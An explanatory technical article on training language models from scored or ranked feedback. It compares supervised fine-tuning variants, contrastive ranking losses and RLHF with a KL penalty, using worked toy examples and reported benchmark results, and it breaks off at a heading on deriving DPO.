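# Contrastive losses, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF for learning from scored responses

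## What is scored feedback, and what do the three approaches do with it?

Contrastive losses, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are three ways of training a language model on responses that people, other models or automatic checks have judged. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which makes it fluent, but its answers can still be wrong or dangerous. So developers collect several responses to the same request, find out which are better, and adjust the model until it favours responses like the better ones.

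Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the good responses by raising their probability, and it does not use the others. A contrastive loss compares responses to the same request and raises the probability of the good ones relative to the bad ones. RLHF first fits a second model, the reward model, to the judgments. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model learns from those scores.

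### Prompts, responses and scores

The text a model receives is a prompt, written x, and the text it returns is a response, written y. A model builds its response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so training works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

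log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

The sequence log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.3. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and 300 tokens with probability 0.5 each give a log-probability of about −208. Any particular response of that length is very unlikely, so the useful quantity is how much training changes its log-probability.

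Scored feedback assigns each response to a prompt a number for its quality. Sorting the responses by score and then discarding the scores turns it into ranked feedback.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used public example of scored feedback. It contains 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, for 255,864 responses in all. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for each rating. Separately, it wrote a critique of each response that ended in an overall score from 1 to 10 (later papers sometimes give this scale as 0 to 10). For a prompt asking for the best time to take vitamin D, a terse answer from Falcon-40B got a 3 for instruction-following, GPT-4's own answer got a 4, and two longer answers from weaker models got a 5. Such ties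 are common enough on a five-point scale to matter when a method needs a single winner.

To check how good such scores are, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs of responses as win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. Random guessing would agree a third of the time. The scores are therefore roughly as reliable as one person's opinion, so any single score is quite noisy.

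People can also rate responses on a scale, and Google's dialogue model LaMDA learned from these absolute ratings. Pairwise choices are more common. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two responses at each step, and picked the more helpful one. Workers trying to provoke bad behaviour instead picked the more harmful one.

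A task with a checkable answer doesn't need a judge. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) credit this kind of feedback with the largest advances in reasoning and tool use in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. It amounts to a score of 0 or 1, which is coarse because two correct programs get the same score even if one is badly written.

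A toy case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose one prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. Before training, the model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their scores, or rewards, are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the lower a response's score, the more likely the model is to produce it. A frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model, will be used to measure how far the model moves during training.

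### What a single pair leaves out

Many contrastive methods accept only pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, so developers have to discard most of UltraFeedback to use it with them. The recipe behind the chat model Zephyr, as described in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), keeps the highest-scoring response and pairs it with one of the other three at random. This discards two of the four responses and all the scores. Collecting the same information from scratch as pairs also takes more work, since rating four responses takes four judgments and comparing every pair takes six.

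In the toy case, the recipe yields D over A, D over B or D over C. The reward gaps are 3, 2 and 1 respectively, but each pair records only that D won. If A is drawn, the training data contain nothing about B and C.

The discarded scores are useful for choosing training pairs, even when the training method doesn't use them. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to score responses from 0 to 9, built pairs from the scores, and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a contrastive loss that uses only which response won. Pairs with a score gap of 2 or 3 produced better models than pairs with a gap of 1, by 1.29 points on a benchmark average, and better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more, by 5.42 points. The absolute scores mattered more. With the mix of gaps held fixed, pairs whose winner scored at least 8 beat pairs whose winner scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.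 A 9 paired with a 7 is therefore more useful for training than a 3 paired with a 1, but a file that records only which response was chosen and which was rejected doesn't distinguish them.

Without the scores, an algorithm also can't weigh one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two candidate models on three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other gives slightly more polished responses on the remaining two, improvements worth 0.2 each. The more polished model wins two of the three comparisons, even though its improvements total only 0.4. They use this kind of case to prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can find the best attainable model for every possible set of preferences.

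Zhao and colleagues prove a stronger result. They assume that a pretrained model has a fixed stock of behaviours and that further training only decides which behaviour handles which prompt. Even with unlimited, error-free rankings, there are always goals for which the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least as the square root of the number of behaviours. For example, suppose a model must use one behaviour for three prompts. Behaviour P is worth 1, 1 and 0 on them, Q is worth 0, 0 and 1, and R is worth 0.9 on each. R has the highest total, at 2.7 against 2 for P and 1 for Q. But R never ranks first on any prompt, and P wins if each behaviour gets two points for first place and one for second.

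Both theorems describe worst cases and assume a model that cannot treat every prompt separately. If a model could choose its response to each prompt independently, rankings alone would be enough to find the best one. Real models share their parameters across all prompts, so some trade-offs between prompts are unavoidable. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than they began.

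There is still a case for using ranks. A person may be unable to decide whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, yet know at once which of two answers is better. Rating scales also don't guarantee that a 5 out of 5 is worth five times as much as a 1 out of 5. Whitfill and Slocum try to address both problems by asking labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs and reported that it took only 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing the better response. The case for comparison is weaker when the judge is a model. He and colleagues trained better models when the judge scored responses one at a time (a benchmark average of 43.45) than when it scored them in pairs (41.47).

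### From choices to a reward

Some of the lost strength of preference comes back if people are inconsistent. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of pairwise choice, assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

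If two responses have equal rewards, people would choose each one 50% of the time. In the toy case, they would choose D over C 73% of the time and D over A 95% of the time, so with enough repeated choices one could calculate the reward gaps from the frequencies.

Whitfill and Slocum have two objections. First, real datasets usually contain a single choice for each pair, so there is no frequency to observe. Second, frequencies saturate. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements about the same gap in reward. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs. The second seems hard to answer. They also found that a model trained on stated payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error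 than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage comes from testing on the same kind of label the first model was trained on, but the result does show that the payments were more than noise.

Training a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become likely under Bradley–Terry. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), or −0.5, −0.27 and −0.05 at those points, so pairs that the reward model already orders confidently barely change it. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding any constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), and the zero point is arbitrary. If scores exist, a developer can skip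 the choices and fit the reward model to the score gaps by least squares.

### The KL penalty and the target policy

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to train the language model to get as much of it as possible. The trouble is that a reward model is trustworthy only near the responses it learned from, and a language model under strong pressure will drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The usual remedy is to charge for drift. For each prompt, RLHF maximises

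J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model π from the reference model π_ref. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and β sets its price.

This problem has an exact solution. Zhao derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, but rearranging the objective is quicker. Take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm:

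J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_target)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive. So J is greatest exactly when π equals π_target, the target policy, and its greatest value is β log Z(x). ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model's distribution over responses.) In the toy case, with β = 1:

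| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 2.009 | 0.427 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 4.702 | 1 (rounded) |

The target policy gives the best response, D, less than half of the probability. It gets a reward of 2.08 and a penalty of 0.54, for a total of 1.55. A model that always answered D would get a reward of 3 but a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30, for a total of 0.70. That is lower than the untrained model's total of 1, which comes from a reward of 1 and no penalty.

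β matters a great deal. At β = 5 the target policy barely leaves the reference, with D at 0.15. At β = 0.5, D reaches 0.75. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the units of a rating scale are not a detail. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt, on the other hand, changes nothing, because the constant cancels against Z.

Even within this one prompt, a ranking is not enough to determine the target policy. If the rewards were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3, the order would be the same, but the target policy would become 0.134, 0.111, 0.082 and 0.673, making C, the second-best response, the least likely.

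The penalty also explains a pattern that Bai and colleagues found in real training runs. For much of RLHF training, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so each further gain in reward requires a larger increase in divergence. In the toy case, likewise, lowering β from 5 to 1 makes the target policy's KL divergence from the reference about 25 times as large, but the gain in reward only about five times as large.

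### Reaching the target in practice

For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute the target policy directly. RLHF approaches it iteratively, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from each score. The update then makes responses that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits each update by removing the benefit of pushing a token's probability further in the favoured direction once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1. Cui and colleagues ran 80 such rounds of 512 samples each, about 41,000 responses, against a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback.

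In the standard pipeline, SFT comes first, and the resulting model is both the starting point and the reference for PPO, though Bai and colleagues did not use a separate SFT stage. Used on its own, SFT minimises −log π(y|x) over the chosen responses. Contrastive losses instead avoid Z(x) by cancelling it. Under the target policy, β log [π_target(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] equals the reward minus β log Z(x), and since Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting one response's value from another's removes it. DPO relies on this cancellation, as do losses that use the scores of a whole list of responses. When a pass/fail check supplies the reward, reinforcement learning can do without the reward model.

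| Approach | Scores or ranks | Reward model | Fresh samples | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Either, to select good responses | No | No | No |
| Contrastive loss | Ranks within a prompt; some losses also use scores | No | Optional | Usually |
| RLHF | Either, to fit the reward model | Yes | Yes, throughout training | Yes |

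## How much can supervised fine-tuning learn from scores?

Ordinary SFT treats every response in its training file alike, so a developer who has scores must choose how to use them. The developer can use the scores to select which responses to train on, use them to weight each response in the loss, or include them in the prompt as an instruction. These methods produce different models, even for the toy prompt with four responses.

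### Keeping the best responses

The simplest method is best-of-n filtering: collect n responses to a prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and run SFT on it.

L = −log π(y_best|x)

If the file contains A, B, C and D once each, the filter keeps only D, and minimising the loss puts all the probability on D. With the KL penalty at β = 1, this result is worse than not training.

Filtering changes the model less when the model writes the n responses itself, because D is often not among them. Four samples from the reference model contain no D 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the best of the four is A, B, C or D with probability 0.026, 0.214, 0.416 and 0.344. A model that imitates these winners gets an expected reward of 2.08, the same as the target policy, with a KL penalty of 0.59 compared with the target policy's 0.54. Best-of-4 therefore comes close to the ideal trade-off without anyone having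 to choose β. The number of samples controls the trade-off instead, and increasing n to 16 raises D's probability to 0.81.

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats the process. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a reward model ranks them, and SFT on the top ones produces the next model. If each round fits its data perfectly, two rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-16, and three rounds equal best-of-64, which gives D a probability of 99.9%. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web-browsing agents, points out that the loss doesn't include the reference model, so only the number of rounds limits drift. It also reports that filtered SFT tends to do worse than reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

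### Weighting by exp(score/β)

Reward-weighted regression keeps every response and multiplies its loss by the exponential of its score:

L = −exp(r(x, y)/β) log π(y|x)

Write d(y|x) for the distribution that the training responses came from. The average loss on a prompt is then

−Σ d(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) log π(y|x)

Multiplying the data probability d(y|x) by the weight exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 over all responses gives a distribution, q(y|x). The average loss is a positive constant times −Σ q(y|x) log π(y|x), which is smallest when π equals q. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for fixed weights on individual tokens.

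If the responses came from the reference model, d equals π_ref and q is exactly the target policy. If the model cannot represent that distribution, minimising the loss finds the closest one it can represent, as measured by KL(π_target ‖ π). In this sense, exponential weighting projects the target policy onto the model. RLHF minimises the same divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π ‖ π_target). Both divergences are zero when π equals π_target, but they favour different approximations when the model cannot match the target. SFT penalises leaving out any response that has substantial probability under the target, while RLHF penalises producing responses that have little. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that RLHF's form of the divergence lets it move probability onto a few high-reward responses faster.

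The result depends heavily on where the data came from. With one copy of each response in the toy case, d is 0.25 for every response and the weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. The optimal probabilities are 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644, so D gets about one and a half times its target probability. This happens because D appears in the file as often as A, while the reference model writes D a quarter as often as A, and the loss has no term to correct for the difference.

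In principle, the correction only requires multiplying each weight by π_ref(y|x)/d(y|x), but this rarely works with real text. UltraFeedback, for instance, doesn't record how likely each model was to produce its response. The ratios are also extreme. Two long responses with reference log-probabilities of −208 and −220 differ in probability by a factor of about 160,000, which would outweigh any difference in their scores. Sampling from the reference model is more practical, as *DRIFT* does for conversations in which a model corrects its own work.

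Even then, a second round needs care, because if the developer samples from the newly trained model and uses the same weights again, the exponential is applied twice, which is equivalent to halving β.

Small values of β also waste data. At β = 1, 100 weighted samples from the toy reference model are about as informative as 41 equally weighted ones, and at β = 0.5 only about 17, because a few copies of D have most of the weight. The weighting can also favor some prompts over others, because adding one point to every score for a prompt multiplies its weight in the loss by e^(1/β) without changing its target policy. Prompts with generous scores would then dominate the training of the shared parameters, unless the developer divides each sample's weight by the total weight for its prompt.

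### Putting the score in the prompt

Score-conditioned SFT trains on every response, good or bad, with its score s as part of the input:

L = −log π(y|x, s)

When using the trained model, the developer asks for a high score. SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, conditions responses on numerical ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and humour. Chain of Hindsight, also from 2023, uses words instead of numbers. A training sequence contains a worse and a better response to the same prompt, labelled as such, and the model learns to write a good response when given the label for a good one.

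Bayes' rule gives the optimum:

π(y|x, s) ∝ d(y|x) P(s|x, y)

In the toy case, asking for a score of 3 returns D every time. Suppose instead that scores of 2 and above are all labeled "good". With samples from the reference model, asking for "good" returns C two-thirds of the time and D one-third, as SFT on a file of only C and D would, so a coarse label discards the same information as a coarse filter.

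Score conditioning can also reach the target policy. If each response is labelled "good" at random with probability exp(r − 3), D always gets the label, C gets it 37% of the time, B 14% and A 5%. For β = 1, conditioning on that label multiplies the reference probabilities by exactly the right factors. In practice, score conditioning is attractive because one model can serve requests for different scores, and bad responses become useful as examples of a low score. It is risky to ask for a score that the data don't contain. For example, the formula doesn't determine what the toy model would write if asked for a 5.

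| Method on the toy prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy, β = 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| Best only, one copy of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best of 4 reference samples | 0.026 | 0.214 | 0.416 | 0.344 |
| exp(score) weights, one copy of each | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| exp(score) weights, reference samples | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| Conditioned on a score of 2 or more, reference samples | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

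### Filtered SFT as a lower bound

There is a more general reason why imitating filtered data should raise the reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward without a KL penalty and rewrite it as an average over the reference model's responses:

Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) = Σ π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] R(x, y)

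For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio in brackets, with rewards that are never negative, gives

Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) ≥ Σ π_ref(y|x) R(x, y) log π(y|x) + constant

If R is 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the sum on the right is the SFT objective on the filtered responses, up to a constant factor. SFT therefore increases a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward when the model matches the reference model, and it becomes looser as the two diverge.

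Their example has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. If the reference policy picks at random, the filtered dataset contains twice as many right pulls as left, so SFT learns to pull right two-thirds of the time. This policy has an expected reward of 0.83, and the lower bound on that reward is 0.79. Pulling right 99% of the time would raise the expected reward to 0.995 but reduce the bound to 0.11, so SFT stays at two-thirds.

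Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound with a second distribution, q, usually a slightly older copy of the model being trained:

L = −[q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] log π(y|x), over the responses that passed the filter

If q is the current model, each refit doubles the odds of pulling right, so the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and on towards 1. The method works only if the filtered data still reflect how often each action succeeds. In the toy case, a filter that always keeps C and D leaves their ratio at two to one after every refit, because neither ever fails.

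Graded scores solve that problem. Qin and Springenberg's other variant, SFT(Q), samples training responses in proportion to their quality. With the unmodified toy scores, this gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Adding importance weights changes these to 0, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45 at the next refit, and eventually puts all the probability on D. That maximises the expected reward but differs from the target policy, because this derivation has no KL penalty. The weights can also become very large, so in practice the training code clips or smooths them.

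The evidence on language models is encouraging but limited. Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. iw-SFT scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. They had no access to the probabilities of the Gemini model that wrote the examples, so they used their own starting model as π_ref and shrank the importance weights heavily. The bound therefore no longer strictly applies, and the experiment tests a heuristic inspired by the theory.

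Their robot-control experiments isolate the value of scores better. On a simulated walking task with data of mixed quality, SFT reached 58.8, SFT(Q) 66.2, and SFT(Q) with importance weights 75.8. On expert data for the same task, all three reached about 109, so scores helped only when the training examples differed in quality.

### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning directly. A policy gradient averages r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own samples. The SFT gradient for a training response y* can take the same form:

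∇log π(y*|x) = average over y from π of [1(y = y*)/π(y|x)] ∇log π(y|x)

Read this way, SFT pays a reward only for an exact match with the training response, and the reward is larger the less likely the match was. If the model gives D a probability of 0.1, the reward for D is 10, and at 0.01 it is 100. Wu and colleagues blame this inverse weighting for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability:

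L = −Σ sg[π(y_t|x, y_<t)] log π(y_t|x, y_<t)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and sg means that the training code treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. This loss has the same gradient as −Σ π(y_t|x, y_<t), so DFT maximises token probabilities, while SFT maximises their logarithms. The factor depends on the model's confidence and not on the response's score, so scores can still affect training only through the choice of responses.

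The instability argument is weaker than it looks. A reward of 100 that occurs once in 100 samples has an average of 1, and SFT computes that average exactly, without sampling. The effect on a token's logit (the raw number that softmax turns into a probability) is also bounded. For a training token with probability p, SFT pushes the logit up by 1 − p and DFT by p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, these are 0.9 and 0.09. DFT's real effect is to learn much less from tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

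This made a large difference in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. They then had the model write four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Training on those answers gave an average of 24.0 with SFT and 35.4 with DFT. DFT also did better in code generation. After training on the top-scoring UltraFeedback response to each of 10,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score rose from 62.2 to 67.7 with DFT but fell to 54.9 with SFT. In mathematics, DFT also beat iw-SFT on four of five models.

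Other results from Wu and colleagues' work count against the explanation or limit it. On factual questions, SFT raised their model's score from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The derivation concerns whole responses, but weighting by the probability of the whole response gave 15.8, no better than the untrained model, and only the token-level version worked. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with the probability of a reference answer as the reinforcement-learning reward. On long answers the probabilities were so small that training stalled, while log-probabilities remained usable.

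Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, explain that reversal by how much the base model already knows. They compared SFT with the plain-probability objective, which is essentially DFT, in three domains:

| Domain | Model | Average probability of training tokens beforehand | SFT | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
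| Unfamiliar text puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

Li and colleagues also tried ordinary SFT that skips every token with a probability below 0.2. It scored 38.2 on the mathematics tests, slightly more than the plain-probability objective. So most of DFT's advantage on these tests seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, and the theory of rectified rewards isn't needed to explain it.

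DFT is also self-reinforcing, since a token that becomes more likely gets more weight. Hu and colleagues show that if every update reaches its optimum, DFT repeatedly multiplies the model's probabilities by the data's probabilities, until only the most common token in the data is left. If each toy response is a single token and we keep C and D from a batch of reference samples, C starts out twice as likely as D. DFT then makes C four times as likely, then eight times, and so on, although D has the higher score.

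Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) restrains this by adding a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Its average score was 31.4 before training, 33.4 after SFT, 29.2 after DFT and 42.0 after ASFT. Adding the same kind of penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0, so the gain needed both DFT and the penalty.

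The choice of loss matters even more when a model trains on its own successes. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter coding model clean up files, kept the attempts that passed an automatic check, and trained the next round's model on them. With SFT, every run stopped between rounds 6 and 8 because the models no longer produced enough successes. At round 6 the success rate was 3.2% with SFT, 22.2% with DFT and 61.5% with ASFT. Training with ASFT on the DFT models' data raised the success rate to 66.8%, so the data could produce a better model than DFT had trained from them. The experiment covered only one task with three starting datasets, but it shows that correct filtering is not enough to keep such a loop going.

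### What positive weights can't do

Every loss so far multiplies a log-probability by a weight that is never negative. Training on a response y with weight w raises its logit by w(1 − π(y|x)) and lowers every other response's logit by w times that response's probability. One SFT step on D therefore raises D's logit by 0.9 and lowers C's by 0.2, B's by 0.3 and A's by 0.4. A's logit falls the most because A was the most likely response, regardless of its score. C's logit falls too, even though C is the second-best answer.

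In a real model, training on a correct response may not make a wrong one less likely. If the two share most of their wording, both can become more likely. According to *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), reweighting changes how strongly the model imitates a response but doesn't fully specify how the remaining probability should be distributed. Tajwar and colleagues found that supervised losses were poor at moving probability from low-reward to high-reward responses, especially when the good responses were rare under the reference model. When good responses were already common, supervised training could be enough.

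Negative weights lower the probability of bad responses directly. They usually come from subtracting an average score, which gives below-average responses negative weights. If the responses are fresh samples from the current model, subtracting the average mainly reduces noise. It doesn't change the expected update, because the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own samples is zero. In the toy case, weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and weights of −1, 0, 1 and 2 both change the four logits by −0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 on average.

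With a fixed file, the same subtraction changes the solution. If the file holds one copy each of responses A to D, with weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the model converges to probabilities of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Subtracting the mean weight gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Because these sum to zero, the pushes on the logits are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375 whatever the model's current probabilities are. The pushes never shrink, so training never converges, and D's probability approaches 1 while A's log-probability falls without limit.

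Negative examples cause trouble because a log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. The push toward a good response weakens as the model learns it, while the push against a bad one strengthens as that response becomes less likely. The probability taken from a bad response also goes mostly to other responses that are already likely. For example, pushing A down raises B's logit three times as much as D's. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the result as catastrophic failure of the model, and notes that removing the negative examples gives the objective an upper bound. But the model then stays closer to the data it learned from, and can make only limited progress before it has to generate new responses.

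## How do contrastive losses learn from rankings?

SFT on a fixed dataset fails when bad responses have negative weights, because the push against them never weakens. A contrastive loss also pushes down the probability of bad responses, but the push shrinks or stops once the good response is far enough ahead. The loss needs only the order of the responses, so a model can learn from rankings as well as scores.

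### Ranking the model's own probabilities

The approach came from text summarisation. A summariser usually learns by SFT on one reference summary per article, which gives it no information about which of two imperfect summaries is better. To measure the effect, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, had a summarisation model, BART, write candidate summaries of news articles. They scored the candidates with ROUGE, which counts word overlaps with the reference summary. BART gave an article's best candidate a higher probability than its worst only 54.8% of the time, barely more than chance.

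BRIO sorts the candidates by score and adds up a hinge loss over every pair:

L = Σ max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + λ × difference in rank)

Here f(y) is the log-probability of a response divided by a power of its length. Without that division, short responses would usually score higher than long ones, because every extra token lowers the log-probability. The hinge is zero if the better response's f(y) exceeds the other's by at least λ times their difference in rank. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall.

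The hinge loss alone produced a model that could rank summaries but could no longer write them. The loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the listed summaries compare, so it stays the same if all of them become less likely together and the model moves that probability to nonsense. Liu and colleagues therefore added the ordinary SFT loss on the reference summary. The best mix, which gave the contrastive term 100 times the weight of the SFT term, raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail news articles from 44.3 to 47.8, and BRIO put 79.6% of the pairs in the right order. About 3% of the reference summaries in the test set contain the phrase "click here", left over from web pages. BART wrote the phrase in 96 of its own summaries and BRIO in none, probably because candidates containing it rarely scored well.

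Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced ROUGE with human preferences and worked with one pair at a time:

L = max(0, δ − log π(chosen|x) + log π(rejected|x)) − λ log π(y_SFT|x)

With the margin δ set to 1, the first term becomes zero once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second term is an SFT loss on y_SFT, which can be a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. This term keeps the model near its starting point, as a KL penalty would, but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

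Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, went back to comparing every pair in a list and dropped the margin:

L = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)) − log π(best|x)

where p(y) is the average log-probability per token. In the toy case, if each response is a single token, the reference model has all six pairs in the wrong order. Each pair pushes the better response's logit up by 1 and the worse one's down by 1, for totals of +3 for D, +1 for C, −1 for B and −3 for A. Scores with their mean subtracted give pushes in the same proportions, but those pushes never stop. The hinge switches each one off as soon as its pair is in order, and four equal probabilities are already enough to bring the ranking term to zero. The SFT term goes on raising D, and the total loss is lowest when D has all the probability. On this prompt, then, RRHF has the same optimum as SFT on D alone, and the ranking term affects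 only how the model gets there.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, use the ranking as a whole. Their loss, PRO, relies on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: someone picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

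L = −Σ_k log [exp p(y_k) / Σ_{i≥k} exp p(y_i)] − w log π(y₁|x)

where w is the weight of the SFT term. In the toy case exp p(y) is just the response's probability, so the reference model gives the ranking D, C, B, A a probability of 0.1 × (0.2/0.9) × (0.3/0.7), or 0.0095. The first choice has the same gradient as SFT on D, which pushes C's logit down by 0.2. The second choice pushes C up by 0.78. The second-best response therefore rises overall, which SFT on the best response can't achieve.

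PRO also uses scores when they are available. At each choice, it multiplies a losing response's p by the gap between its score and the winner's, and the winner's p by the largest of those gaps. Song and colleagues found that this weighting could replace the SFT term. With rankings of three responses, one of them written by ChatGPT, the average reward stayed at about 68 when they removed either the SFT term or the score gaps, but fell to 43 when they removed both. They suggest that the gaps prevent the loss from penalizing responses that are nearly as good as the best.

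A simpler reason may be that with three unequally good responses, the winner has the largest multiplier, so the total upward push is bigger than the total downward push, as if the loss contained some SFT. With only two responses, the multipliers are equal and the effect disappears. The results fit this explanation. Removing the SFT term cut BLEU (another measure of overlap with reference text) from 21.5 to 9.9 on pairs, but only from 23.1 to 21.8 and from 22.1 to 18.3 on the two datasets with three responses per prompt.

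All four losses compare the probabilities the model gives to different responses, but it isn't obvious that a better response should always be more likely. With β = 5, the target policy for the toy prompt gives A to D probabilities of 0.32, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.15. This policy is the exact optimum for that KL penalty, but the worse response in every pair is more likely, so each of these losses would push the model away from it. DPO instead compares how much training has changed each response's probability, and its loss follows directly from the formula for the target policy.

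### Deriving DPO from the target policy

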